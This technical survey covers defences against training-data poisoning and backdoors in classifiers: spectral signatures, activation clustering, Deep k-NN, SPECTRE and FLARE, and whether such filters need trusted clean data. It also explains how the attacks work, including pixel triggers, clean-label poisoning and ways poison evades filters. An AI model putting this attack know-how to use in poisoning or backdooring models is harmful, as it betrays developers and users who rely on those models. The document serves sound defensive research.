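# Filtering poisoned training data by outlier detection on learned representations, and the need for clean data

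## How training data is poisoned and how a filter tries to clean it

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker alters or adds training examples so that the resulting machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. Such attacks are possible because modern models need more data than anyone can check by hand, and developers get much of it from strangers. An outsider can leave corrupted files on the web for a collection program to pick up, or send them directly to a service that learns from its users. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues describe both routes in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020).

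There are few documented cases of poisoning. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in under 24 hours in 2016, and several campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's spam classifier. Both systems kept learning from new input after release, so attackers could poison their training data by sending them messages.

A developer who distrusts the training data can try to clean it with a filter, which scores each example by how suspicious it looks and removes the highest-scoring ones before the final training run. An older term for this is data sanitization.

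### One class, 250 bad images

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images in each. Suppose the class "bird" holds 4,750 real birds and 250 aeroplanes that are labelled "bird" and have one grey pixel near the bottom right corner. A network trained on all ten classes will still recognise ordinary birds and ordinary planes, but it will usually classify a plane with the grey pixel as a bird. The pixel is the trigger, and the hidden behaviour it sets off is a backdoor.

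The example comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, who added 250 poisoned images to the 5,000 already in the class. On ordinary test images, their poisoned networks were 92–93% accurate, the same as networks trained on clean data. On marked images, the networks gave the attacker's answer between 74% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on the mark and the classes. The poisoning rate is 5% of the class but only 0.5% of the whole training set. Papers report both kinds of figure, so readers need to know which one a given rate refers to.

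### What the attacker is after

Some attackers try to make the whole model less accurate. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attack on SpamBayes, an early statistical spam filter, in which attackers sent spam full of words from ordinary correspondence. After the filter trained on those messages, it began to score legitimate mail as spam. This kind of damage shows up in the accuracy figures that developers watch. Such attacks also work best on simple models because a large network can memorise odd examples without getting worse on the rest, as Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*.

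An attack on a single input is much harder to notice. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) took a network that had already learned general image features and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. To make it misread one chosen fish, they altered a photograph of a dog, too slightly for a person to notice, until the network's internal representation of the dog nearly matched that of the fish. Then they added the photograph, correctly labelled, to 1,800 others. They repeated this for 1,099 test images, both dogs and fish, and it worked every time. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2% from 99.5%. The setup favored the attack somewhat, since the last layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images and could fit almost anything. When they retrained every layer of a different network,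 they needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

An attacker who plants a backdoor doesn't have to choose the victim in advance. The usual example, described in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), is a 2017 attack on a traffic-sign classifier. The attackers added a sticker to images of stop signs and labelled them as speed limit signs. After training, anyone who put the sticker on a stop sign could make the classifier read it as a speed limit sign. Tests on clean images don't reveal the backdoor, and only the attacker knows which sticker triggers it.

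The 250 planes make up a dirty-label attack, meaning that their labels are false, so anyone who inspects the data may notice them. Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and ran it over a training set of 50,000 that contained 100 poisoned ones. About 20 of the 300 images that fitted their labels worst were poisoned, and several of those were visibly mislabelled.

A clean-label attack leaves every label correct. Stamping the grey pixel on real birds is not enough, because the network can recognise a bird without the pixel and so is unlikely to learn it. When Tsipras and colleagues tried the standard attack using only correctly labelled images, it exceeded 50% success in just one class at a poisoning rate of 25%. They then slightly distorted the images before adding the pixel, which made the birds harder to recognise and the pixel an easier clue. NIST regards clean-label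 attacks as the more realistic threat in fields where the attacker submits examples and somebody else labels them, as antivirus engines do with malware.

### Where the filter looks

An image enters a network as a list of pixel values. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations, and the activations from a chosen layer are the network's representation of the image. Early layers respond to features such as edges. The last few layers carry the information the network uses to choose a class, and filters usually use the activations from one of these layers. Tran and colleagues chose a block near the end because, on average, it let them remove the most poison.

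Poisoned images are hard to detect from their pixels, because one grey pixel among 1,024 barely changes a picture and birds differ from one another by far more than that. When Tran and colleagues tried their method on raw images, the signal was too weak to find. Training strengthens the signal, because the grey pixel predicts the label "bird" almost perfectly in the poisoned data and the network learns to respond to it strongly. Chen and colleagues explain that a real bird and a marked plane get the same label but produce different late activations, because the network relies on bird features for the first and on plane features plus the mark for the second.

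They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned. A standard algorithm split each class into two clusters, which ideally would be the clean and the poisoned images. Working from activations, it put 99.97% of images on the right side. Working from pixels it managed 58.6%, which is worse than declaring every image clean. (At 33% poison the pixels did better, 90.8%, though these are very simple images.)

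The whole procedure, applied to the birds, runs as follows.

1. Train a network on all 50,000 images, poison included. It will pick up the backdoor, and nobody will ever deploy it.
2. Pass every training image through this network again and record its representation.
3. Take one class at a time and score each image by how far it departs from the others with the same label. Comparing across classes would be useless, since planes differ from birds anyway. Inside the class "bird", a plane is the odd one out. Tran and colleagues score each image along the direction in which the class varies most, while Chen and colleagues look for two clusters.
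4. Remove the images with the highest scores. Tran and colleagues assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned images and remove one and a half times as many, so a limit of 250 means 375 removals.
5. Train a new network on what remains, from random starting weights.

Training from scratch in step 5 matters because the old weights already contain the backdoor. Chen and colleagues also tried a quicker repair, in which they gave the poisoned images their true labels and kept training the old network. This took 14 passes over the relabeled images, while training from scratch took 80 passes over the full data. The quicker repair reduced the error rate on test digits, clean and poisoned combined, from about a third to under 2%.

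### Who controls what

Filters assume a threat model, which specifies what the attacker and the defender can each do. The attacker controls part of the data and, in a dirty-label attack, its labels, while the defender controls training. Tran and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture and the training algorithm.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the defender's position in *SCR*, a paper named after the detector they propose. The defender can read all the data and choose any architecture, but doesn't know whether any of the data is poisoned, how much of it is, what the trigger looks like or which class it targets. The upper limit in step 4 therefore assumes more than this defender knows.

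Data filtering does not cover attacks that tamper with a finished model. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that edited weights may leave no trace in the training data, in which case a data filter cannot detect the attack.

### How to tell whether a filter worked

The true positive rate is the share of the 250 poisoned images that the filter removes. The false positive rate is the share of clean images that it removes by mistake. Suppose the filter removes 375 images from the "bird" class, including all 250 poisoned planes. Its true positive rate is 100%, but it also removes 125 of the 4,750 real birds, a false positive rate of 2.6% within that class. Because the defender does not know which class the attacker chose, the filter also removes 375 images from each of the other nine classes. Over the whole training set, it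 discards 3,500 of the 49,750 clean images, or 7%.

Attack success rate belongs to the retrained network. Put the trigger on test images that are not birds and count how many the network calls birds. In the notation of Tsipras and colleagues, where T(x) is image x with the trigger added and f is the trained model, it is

Pr[ f(T(x)) = target label | true label ≠ target label ].

The condition excludes real birds because labeling a bird correctly is not a success for the attacker. In experiments by Tran and colleagues, networks trained only on clean data still gave the attacker's answer up to 8% of the time through ordinary mistakes, so zero is not always the right benchmark.

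A filter's true positive rate does not reliably predict the attack success rate after retraining. In one attack on the "bird" class, the filter of Tran and colleagues missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, a true positive rate of only 77%. After retraining, the attack success rate still dropped from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained on clean data. But Shafahi and colleagues cite an earlier backdoor attack that needed only about 50 training examples. Against such an attack, a filter could catch 80% of 250 poisoned images and still leave 50, enough for a working backdoor.

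A high true positive rate can also come at an absurd price. Yang and colleagues tested a rival detector called AGPD on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 images in 200 classes, against an attack with 300 poisoned images. It caught 293 of them. It also flagged 33% of the clean images, which is roughly 33,000 pictures thrown away to get rid of 293. (Deleting the entire training set would have caught all 300.)

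Clean accuracy, the retrained network's accuracy on ordinary test images, can fail to show that a filter has wasted clean data, because it is averaged over all classes. Yang and colleagues compared a perfect filter, which removed exactly the poisoned images, with a control that removed images at random, as many from each class as their own detector had flagged. On Tiny ImageNet, overall accuracy was almost the same, 63.0% with the perfect filter and 62.9% with the random one, but accuracy in the class that the attacker had targeted was 88.2% and 67.6% respectively. A filter also has to find the poisoned images to remove a backdoor, because shrinking the data is not enough. Random removal left attack success at 94% on CIFAR-10 and at 60% on Tiny ImageNet, where the perfect filter brought it to about 1%.

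### From network packets to deep networks

The idea predates deep learning. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) applied it to anomaly detectors, programs that learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the detector learns to treat that attack as normal. The paper split 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small model on each. These 100 "micro-models" voted on each packet in a further stretch of traffic, and the final detector trained only on packets that few of them had flagged as abnormal. A detector named Anagram went from catching none of the attacks in the test traffic when trained on raw data to catching all of them after this filtering, while its false alarm rate on the busiest server rose only from 0.07% to 0.10%.

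The vote relies on each attack appearing only briefly and so corrupting few of the micro-models. When Cretu and colleagues put the same attack packet into every slice, detection fell to between 29% and 38%. Their answer was to have separate sites exchange models of abnormal traffic, because they expected an attacker to struggle to saturate all the sites at once.

Other early filters judged a training example by its effect on accuracy. One, designed for spam, dropped any message that made the classifier worse. Chen and colleagues explain that this approach does not work for backdoors in deep networks, because retraining a large network to test each example takes far too much computation, and a backdoor does not reduce accuracy on the defender's data, which includes no images with the trigger. Outlier detection, which others had proposed in 2017 against attacks on overall accuracy, was much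 less effective without a clean dataset to calibrate it.

In 2018, Tran and colleagues and Chen and colleagues each introduced a filter that moved the search for outliers into the network's own representations. NIST judges that such methods have worked for standard convolutional image classifiers but work less well against stealthy attacks that use little poisoned data.

Chen and colleagues presented their defence as the first of its kind to need no verified and trusted data. But their quickest way to decide which of two clusters is poisoned is to pick the smaller, which is safe only if less than half of the class is poisoned. Tran and colleagues need an upper limit on the number of poisoned images. Yang and colleagues, eight years later, ask for 30 images per class that somebody has vouched for, and Abbasi and colleagues count limited access to such images among the practical constraints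 on any defence. If the attacker could have reached any image in the collection, those 30 may be poisoned too, so it is unclear which data the defender can assume is clean.

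## The case that poisoned examples give themselves away

A defender would not need images known to be clean if the poisoned ones stood out on their own. There is a good argument that they do. Everything in a marked image of a plane except one pixel is evidence for "plane". For the network to classify the image as "bird", its response to that pixel has to outweigh its response to everything else. The pixel must therefore change the representation a great deal, and in much the same way for all 250 planes, while the representations of the 4,750 birds lack this change.

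### Why training amplifies the trigger

Tran and colleagues attribute the effect to training, which strengthens the model's response to whatever predicts the label. A beak is decent evidence for "bird", but some birds face away from the camera, while the grey pixel predicts the label every time. A stronger response to the pixel lowers the error on the marked images and barely changes it on the rest.

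The experiment compared three ways of scoring 5,000 correctly labelled images and 500 poisoned ones: the length of each vector, its overlap with a random direction, and its overlap with the direction in which the data vary most. On raw pixels, none of the three separated the groups. On learned representations, vector length separated them a little, with substantial overlap, and a random direction was also inadequate. The direction of greatest variation separated them clearly, so a filter has to find the right direction rather than rely on vector length.

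Chen and colleagues give another reason this should work even when a class has natural subgroups. A backdoored network must still distinguish real planes from real birds, so the marked planes end up near the real planes. Training does not require it to distinguish one kind of bird from another. They merged the handwritten digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it with marked 4s, 5s and 6s. The poisoned digits landed close to the genuine 4s, 5s and 6s, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less separated from one another.

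### Spectral signatures, line by line

Tran and colleagues' filter turns this into a short calculation. For one class of n images, R(x) denotes the representation of image x, a vector of d numbers.

1. Average the n representations and subtract the average from each, so that the class is centred on zero.
2. Stack the centred vectors as the rows of an n × d matrix and compute its top right singular vector, v. This is the direction of length one along which the class is most spread out.
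3. Score each image by projecting its centred vector onto v and squaring the result: τ = ((R(x) − average) · v)². The square is there because v has no preferred sign, and the poison may lie at either end.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned images, ε. (Elsewhere in this section ε is a fraction.)
5. Do the same for every other class, then retrain from random weights on what is left.

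At least 125 of the 375 images removed from the "bird" class are therefore clean, even if the ranking is perfect. The filter removes extra images so that it can still catch poisoned ones that rank below some clean ones.

When should the ranking be good? Treat the class as a mixture of a clean distribution D, with weight 1 − ε, and a poisoned distribution W, with weight ε. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and let Δ be the vector between their means. Tran and colleagues call the two groups ε-spectrally separable if some threshold on the projection onto v leaves less than a fraction ε of the clean data above it and less than a fraction ε of the poison below it. Their lemma gives a condition for this:

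‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that v points roughly from one mean towards the other. The covariance of the mixture is

(1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The first two terms describe the spread inside each group and together contribute at most σ² in any direction. The last term comes from the gap between the groups, and it adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line that joins the means. Since v is the direction of greatest variance, the variance along v is at least that large. It is also at most σ² + ε(1 − ε)(v · Δ)². Put the two bounds together and

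(v · Δ)² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε)).

Under the lemma's condition, the right-hand side is at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖², so most of the gap is visible along v.

The second part uses Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution, at most a fraction σ²/t² of the data can lie further than t from the mean. This fraction is ε when t = σ/√ε.

With σ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the condition requires the means to be about 11 apart, with at least 9.95 of that distance along v. If the separation along v is 9.95, the class average is 0.50 from the clean mean and 9.45 from the poisoned mean in that direction. At least 95% of each group lies within 4.47 of its own mean. So at least 95% of the clean images project to within 4.97 of the class average, and at least 95% of the poisoned ones project to more than 4.98 from it, which leaves almost no gap between the two ranges.

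With ε = 0.01, the required distance rises to about 24.5. Rarer poison must lie farther out because the variance it adds is roughly ε times the squared distance, and this variance must exceed the natural spread of the class by a fixed factor. An attacker who needs fewer poisoned images can therefore evade detection more easily.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Chebyshev's inequality covers even the worst possible distribution, and ordinary data have far fewer extreme points than it allows. In a normal distribution, fewer than one point in 100,000 lies more than 4.47 standard deviations from the mean, while Chebyshev's inequality allows one in 20. Poison much closer than 11 standard deviations may therefore still be easy to find.

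The lemma also guarantees less than it seems to. Up to 237 of the 4,750 clean birds may lie beyond the threshold, and if all of them outranked the poison, removing 375 images would catch only 138 planes. The lemma also assumes infinite data. For a finite sample, Tran and colleagues require ‖Δ‖² ≥ 10σ²/ε and on the order of d log n/ε images. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021), which sets out to improve on this filter, reproduced the experiment with representations of d = 4,096 numbers. At ε = 0.05, d/ε alone is about 82,000, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images. The guarantee doesn't strictly cover the case it was written for, so the argument depends mainly on the experiments.

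### What the filter caught on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues chose four pairs of classes by hand, such as aeroplane images labelled as birds, and four at random. The trigger was a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape, mostly in a random colour and position. Each attack added 250 or 500 images to a class of 5,000.

Before filtering anything, they looked at the singular values, which measure how spread out a class is along its main directions. The top three for clean birds were 1,194, 1,116 and 968. With marked planes added, they were 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. For clean cats, the top value was 1,017. With marked cars added, the top value was 1,884 and the second was 1,031. In both classes, a new, larger value appeared at the top, and the old leading values moved down one place, nearly unchanged. This pattern would be expected if the poison adds one strong direction of its own.

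The full results cover 18 backdoors at two poisoning rates. In 20 of the 36 runs, the filter removed every poisoned image. After retraining, the attack success rate was always within 1.5 percentage points of the rate for a network trained without poisoned images.

In five of the 18 runs with 250 poisoned images, the filter left seven or more of those images behind (57 in the worst run), and in all five the backdoor had worked less than 90% of the time before filtering. In the other 13 runs the filter left at most one, and in 12 of those the backdoor had worked more than 95% of the time. Roughly, the filter missed the poison that the network had only partly learned. This is the paper's best evidence for the general argument, because it links how visible a backdoor is to how well it works.

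The evidence still comes from one dataset of small pictures, with similar results on a second network design. One anonymous conference reviewer of Tran and colleagues' paper remained unconvinced after their reply, because a class such as "mammals" contains bears, dogs and cats, and the filter might mistake one of these groups for the poison. The published paper tests a similar case by merging cats and dogs into a "pets" class and adding marked cars as the poison. The filter removed every marked car in all eight runs, but the test is a mild one because cats and dogs are rather alike. The same reviewer complained that nobody had considered an attacker who knows about the filter, and the published paper doesn't test one.

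### Two clusters instead of one direction

Activation clustering, Chen and colleagues' method, uses more of the representation. It takes the activations of the last hidden layer and compresses them to ten numbers per image with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent sources of variation. The compression is needed because distances between points become less informative when each point has thousands of coordinates. The standard k-means algorithm then splits each class into two groups by placing two centres and assigning each image to the nearer one.

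The algorithm returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also points out. A separate rule is therefore needed to decide whether to treat one of them as poisoned. Chen and colleagues offer three.

The test that takes the least computation compares the sizes of the two clusters. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the clusters split 85 to 15, while clean classes tended to split more evenly. But clean splits were as uneven as 70 to 30, and a class of road signs with 30% poison split 71 to 29, so size alone could not have distinguished the two.

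Another rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned classes scored higher, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored 0.09 and 0.10.

The most reliable rule also takes the most computation. The defender removes the suspect cluster, trains a new network without it, and uses that network to classify the removed images. It should classify most real birds as birds and most marked planes as planes. Chen and colleagues divide the number of images classified under their given label by the number classified under the most common other class, and they treat the cluster as poisoned if the ratio is below one. In their tests the ratio never exceeded 0.13 for a poisoned cluster and never fell below 3.5 for a clean one. The defender also learns which class the poison came from.

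This last rule needs no limit on the number of poisoned images, which is an advance on spectral signatures. But it works only if the new network can learn what a bird is from the remaining images. If the defender removed the 4,750 real birds and trained on the 250 planes, the new network would probably classify the real birds as something else, and the rule would mark them as poisoned.

Clustering was almost perfect on handwritten digits and perfect on the road signs. It also worked on text. Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. The method found all of these reviews when they made up 10% of the negative class.

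Coloured photographs are harder to filter. The 2021 overview reports that a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 leaves the two groups poorly separated. Hayase and colleagues found the same even after they gave clustering an unfair advantage, an oracle that identified the cluster with the greater share of poison. Their version could remove one and a half times as many images as were poisoned. It caught 375 poisoned images when there were 500, 54 when there were 250, and 11 when there were 125.

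### Poison without a common trigger

An attack on a single input may involve only a few images, which need not share a trigger, so there may be no extra cluster or strong new direction to find. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead look for images whose representations sit among those of another class. If an attacker alters pictures of frogs to get a plane misclassified, as Shafahi and colleagues did with a dog and a fish, the altered pictures are still correctly labelled "frog", but their representations sit among those of planes.

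For each image, their filter finds the k training images with the nearest representations and discards the image if its label is not the most common one among them. Unlike the two filters above, this one compares images across classes.

The choice of k matters because poisoned images are also one another's neighbours. With five poisoned frogs and k = 3, a frog's three nearest neighbours might all be poisoned, and the filter would keep it. If k is more than twice the number of poisoned images, they cannot form a majority, and the planes around them should outvote them. A defender doesn't know that number, but a large k also works. Peri and colleagues recommend setting k between one and two times the number of images in a class.

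They tried it on two attacks. In the first, which follows the method of Shafahi and colleagues, they added 16 batches of 50 altered images to CIFAR-10. The filter caught 799 of the 800 and discarded 0.6% of the clean images. A simpler filter, which removes the images farthest from the centre of their class, caught 395. In the second attack, each batch surrounded the victim with five altered images, in a set of only 500 images. Over 102 batches, the filter caught all 510 altered images and discarded 4.3% of the clean data. The simpler filter caught 509 but discarded 9.1%.

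The vote can fail if the victim's class is small, since there may be too few clean neighbours to win it. The defence's success rate fell once that class had less than about 70% as many images as the others. Duplicating images until the classes were equal in size brought it back to nearly 100%.

A larger limitation is that the network that produced the representations in both experiments had been trained only on clean data, including 48,000 images in the second. The setting is realistic enough, because people often download a general-purpose network and adapt it with a little data of their own. But a defender who has a network trained on 48,000 clean images is already trusting a lot of data, even if the filter doesn't need a list of trusted examples. Peri and colleagues also warn that the method may do worse if the poison does not cluster in this way.

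### Poison in a quiet direction

Hayase and colleagues found that spectral signatures can fail when few images are poisoned, even though the attack still works. This weakness is easy to miss in the original results. They reran the filter on a single-pixel attack that caused trucks to be classified as deer. With 500 poisoned images, the filter removed 471. With 250 it removed 103, and with 125 it removed none and discarded 187 clean deer images instead. In the 125-image case, attack success rose from 63% before filtering to 83% after retraining, though some of the increase may be chance because they trained only once per setting.

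The direction of greatest variation may have nothing to do with the poison. Suppose the representations of clean deer images have a variance of 100 along one direction, perhaps related to the background, and a variance of 1 along another. Suppose also that 5% of the class is poison, shifted by 5 units along the second direction. The shift adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 25, or about 1.2, to the variance there, bringing it to about 2.2. The poison is five standard deviations from the clean mean along the second direction and should be easy to spot, but the top singular vector still lies along the first.

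The remedy is to rescale the data so that clean images vary equally in every direction, which is called whitening. In the example, both clean variances become 1, and the variance along the poisoned direction is 2.2, now the largest. But whitening requires the covariance of the clean data, and the defender has only the mixture. Whitening with the mixture's covariance would shrink the 2.2 to 1 as well, so the poisoned direction would no longer stand out.

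SPECTRE avoids this problem with a robust estimator, an algorithm designed to recover the covariance of the clean majority from contaminated data. It computes an estimate, looks for a measure that places more points far from the center than a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution would predict, discards those outlying points, and repeats until it finds no excess.

1. Project the representations onto their k leading directions, because estimating a covariance in 4,096 dimensions takes far more than 5,000 images.
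2. Estimate the clean mean and covariance robustly.
3. Whiten all the data, poison included, with that estimate.
4. Score each image and remove the highest-scoring ones, again one and a half times the assumed number of poisoned images.

The score in step 4 is a compromise. Projection onto the single top direction works when the poison is concentrated there but fails when it spreads over several. The total length of the whitened vector has the opposite problem. Writing h for a whitened representation and Σ for the covariance of all the whitened data, the score is

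τ = hᵀQh / trace(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1)).

With α = 0, every direction counts equally. As α grows, the score puts more weight on the directions with excess variance, until only the top one counts. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4 throughout. For one attack with 500 poisoned images, filtering by the top direction alone left 118 of them in the data, while filtering with α = 4 left none.

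Whitening matters most when poison is scarce. With 125 poisoned images and a single-pixel trigger, the scoring step caught none without whitening, 51 with whitening based on the ordinary covariance, and 124 with whitening based on the robust estimate.

SPECTRE also identifies the class under attack by running on every class and picking the one whose images have the highest average score after whitening. It picked the right class in every attack that succeeded more than a third of the time. It then removes images only from that class, whereas spectral signatures removes images from all ten, including the nine that contain only clean images. This advantage depends on there being only one target class.

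These results support a stronger argument than the 2018 papers could. On the truck-to-deer attack, SPECTRE caught nearly all the poisoned images when there were enough to create a backdoor. It caught 59 of 62 and 30 of 31, but none of 15, which were too few to create one. Against the clean-label attacks of Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, it removed every poisoned image whenever the attack's success rate exceeded 10%. In one such case, with 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures caught one and clustering caught 17.

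*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) gives theoretical support for this case. It studies a trigger that shifts every input by the same vector, and proves that, for a shift of a given size, the most effective direction is the one in which the density of clean data falls off fastest. For bell-shaped data, this is the direction with the least variance. If the result carries over to representations, an effective trigger will tend to lie where spectral signatures is least likely to detect it and where whitening helps most. But the paper also shows that if the clean data fill only some of the available dimensions, an arbitrarily small shift out of them is enough, so poisoned inputs can still be very close to clean ones.

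In further tests by Hayase and colleagues, some poisoned examples escaped detection and still worked. They tried four attacks on each of nine more pairs of classes, and in six of the 36 runs, attack success stayed above 10% after filtering with SPECTRE. All six used a trigger of three pixels, with only one of the three on any given training image, which spreads the poison over several directions. The most successful attack used 125 images of dogs labeled as cats. SPECTRE removed only one of them, and the retrained network gave the attacker's answer 67% of the time. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges clean and poisoned images at an earlier layer, so they can't be told apart in the layer SPECTRE examines.

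### Looking at every layer

The filters above read a single layer, usually a late one, and depend on the poison showing up there. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) plotted representations from shallow, middle and deep layers of a poisoned network and found that the best layer for detecting the poison depends on the attack.

The hardest cases are attacks without a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts each image's label to the next class, so a marked plane is labeled a car and a marked car is labeled a bird. In an untargeted attack, the marked images get random wrong labels. In both, the trigger alone no longer predicts the label, which removes the main reason a network would amplify it. For all-to-all attacks that used a small patch as the trigger, the poisoned examples were distinct in the shallow and middle layers, but the separation faded in the deeper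 ones.

FLARE collects evidence from all the network's layers. A convolutional layer produces many feature maps, which are grids of numbers that show where in the image some feature occurs. FLARE finds the least typical number in each map, using the network's record of typical values, and joins these numbers into one vector per image. It then compresses the vectors and groups the entire dataset by density, without first dividing it by label.

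FLARE decides which of two groups is poisoned by gradually raising the density that a group must have to count as one cluster and recording how long each group holds together. Clean images soon split into classes such as planes and birds, while poisoned images share the trigger and tend to stay together. FLARE flags the group that stays together over the wider range of density thresholds, whatever its size. Late layers separate the clean classes and can distort this comparison, so the algorithm drops these layers one at a time until the clean images form a coherent group.

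Hou and colleagues ran 22 attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the dataset poisoned. Activation clustering caught more than 90% of the poison in six of the eight attacks with a single target class. In the other 14 attacks, which were all-to-all or untargeted, it caught less than 1% each time. FLARE caught at least 98% in the single-target attacks and at least 95% in the all-to-all attacks. Its worst result was 80.5%, on an untargeted attack that warps images slightly. It never flagged more than 0.3% of the clean data.

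These experiments cover a wide range of attacks, but all of them use many poisoned images. A 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, and the lowest rate Hou and colleagues tried, 2%, is 1,000. SPECTRE's most impressive results involve 125 or fewer. FLARE may do as well with so few, but these experiments don't test that.

### What takes the place of clean data

None of these filters asks for a list of trusted images, but each of them needs something else to be true.

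| Filter | What the defender supplies | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures (Tran and colleagues) | A limit on the number of poisoned images per class | Most of each class is clean, and the poison dominates its main direction of spread |
| Activation clustering (Chen and colleagues) | A rule for condemning a cluster | Most of each class is clean, and the poison forms its own cluster |
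| Deep k-NN (Peri and colleagues) | A value of k and, in the tests, a network trained on clean data | The labels of neighbouring images are mostly right |
| SPECTRE (Hayase and colleagues) | The number of poisoned images | There is one target class, mostly clean, with roughly Gaussian representations |
| FLARE (Hou and colleagues) | A stability threshold | Most of the dataset is clean, and the poison is more tightly packed than clean data |

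The assumption that most examples are clean is probably the safest of these over a whole dataset, but within a single class an attacker can break it with little poisoned data. In Tiny ImageNet, replacing 251 of the 500 images in one class gives the attacker a majority of that class with about 0.25% of the dataset. The filter would then treat the clean images as outliers and might well remove them. FLARE is less exposed because it pools all the classes, but it also assumes that the larger group is clean when it decides which layers to drop.

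A limit on ε has to come from outside the data. For instance, a defender might know what share of the images came from anonymous contributors. A limit that is too low leaves poison in the dataset, while one that is too high removes more clean data than necessary. With a limit of 10% per class, spectral signatures discards 15% of the dataset, even if nobody has attacked it. According to Hayase and colleagues, SPECTRE is fairly tolerant of removing too many or too few images, once the number removed reaches the true number of poisoned ones. They say less about how a defender would learn how many images are poisoned.

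Deep k-NN relies on the training labels, which suits clean-label attacks because their labels are correct by definition. In a dirty-label attack, however, the attacker has set some of the labels that Deep k-NN counts as votes.

Choosing a filter's settings also tends to require clean data. Chen and colleagues say the ideal way to choose a silhouette threshold is to measure the score on a clean, trusted dataset. Hou and colleagues set FLARE's stability threshold at 0.02, and anything from 0.01 to 0.03 worked, but at 0.05 the filter flagged 34% of the clean images under one attack and 41% under another. They could measure this because they knew which images were poisoned, information a defender with real data would not have.

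All five filters also rely on poison differing from clean data somewhere in the network, and whether it does depends on the attacker as well as the network. Yang and colleagues object that statistics computed over a class can miss poison that blends into it, and an attacker who has read these papers has good reason to make the poison blend in.

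## The case that a filter needs data known to be clean

The circularity argument for trusted data is that an attacker who can alter a dataset can also alter any statistics a filter computes from it to decide what is normal. The filter therefore has to get those statistics from data the attacker couldn't alter.

### Poison that stretches the ruler

Suppose a dataset contains 900 clean numbers, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 100 numbers that an attacker has set to 10. A common rule flags any number more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the mean and standard deviation come from the clean numbers alone, the poisoned numbers lie ten standard deviations out, and the rule flags all of them.

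The defender has only the mixture, which has a mean of 1. The spread of the clean numbers contributes 0.9 to its variance, and the gap between the groups contributes 0.9 × 0.1 × 10² = 9, so its standard deviation is about 3.15. The poison now scores (10 − 1)/3.15 = 2.86 and passes the filter.

Moving the poison further away doesn't expose it. If it makes up a fraction ε of the data and sits at distance D from the clean mean, its score is

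(1 − ε)D / √((1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)D²),

which stays below √((1 − ε)/ε) however large D becomes. For ε = 0.1 that limit is exactly 3, so the rule can never flag the poison, even at a distance of a million. Statisticians call this masking. With 5% poison the limit rises to 4.36, and the rule works once the poison is more than about 4.2 from the clean mean.

Better statistics can solve this problem without clean data, provided the poison is a minority. The median of the 1,000 numbers is about 0.14. If the filter also estimates the spread from medians, the poison scores about 8.6 and the rule catches it. SPECTRE's robust estimator applies the same idea in many dimensions. But if the attacker supplies 600 of the 1,000 numbers, the median is 10 and the clean numbers become the outliers.

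In a deep network, the attacker has a second way to undermine the filter, because the poison also helps train the network that produces the filter's input activations. A trusted set corrects the statistics but does not change the network. Most of the methods below pass their trusted images through a network that already contains the backdoor, because training on the poison makes the trigger visible.

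### Knowing the centre and estimating it

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much the circularity weakens a defence. Their attacker aims to reduce overall accuracy, knows the clean data and the defence, and can add points but not change existing ones. The defender removes outliers and then trains a two-class linear classifier.

The filter applies two tests based on the centroid of each class, which is the average of its examples. The first discards any point too far from its own class's centroid. The second projects each point onto the line joining the two centroids and discards those too far along it. Steinhardt and colleagues compared an "oracle" filter, which uses the true centroids, with a realistic one that computes them from the poisoned data.

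They used handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST and 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. Against the oracle, no attack they tried raised the test error above 4% on either dataset, even when the attacker added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. They also calculated approximate ceilings on the damage any attack could do, 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs. When the filter had to estimate the centroids, the same amount of poison raised the error from about 1% to 40% on the digits and to 22% on the photographs.

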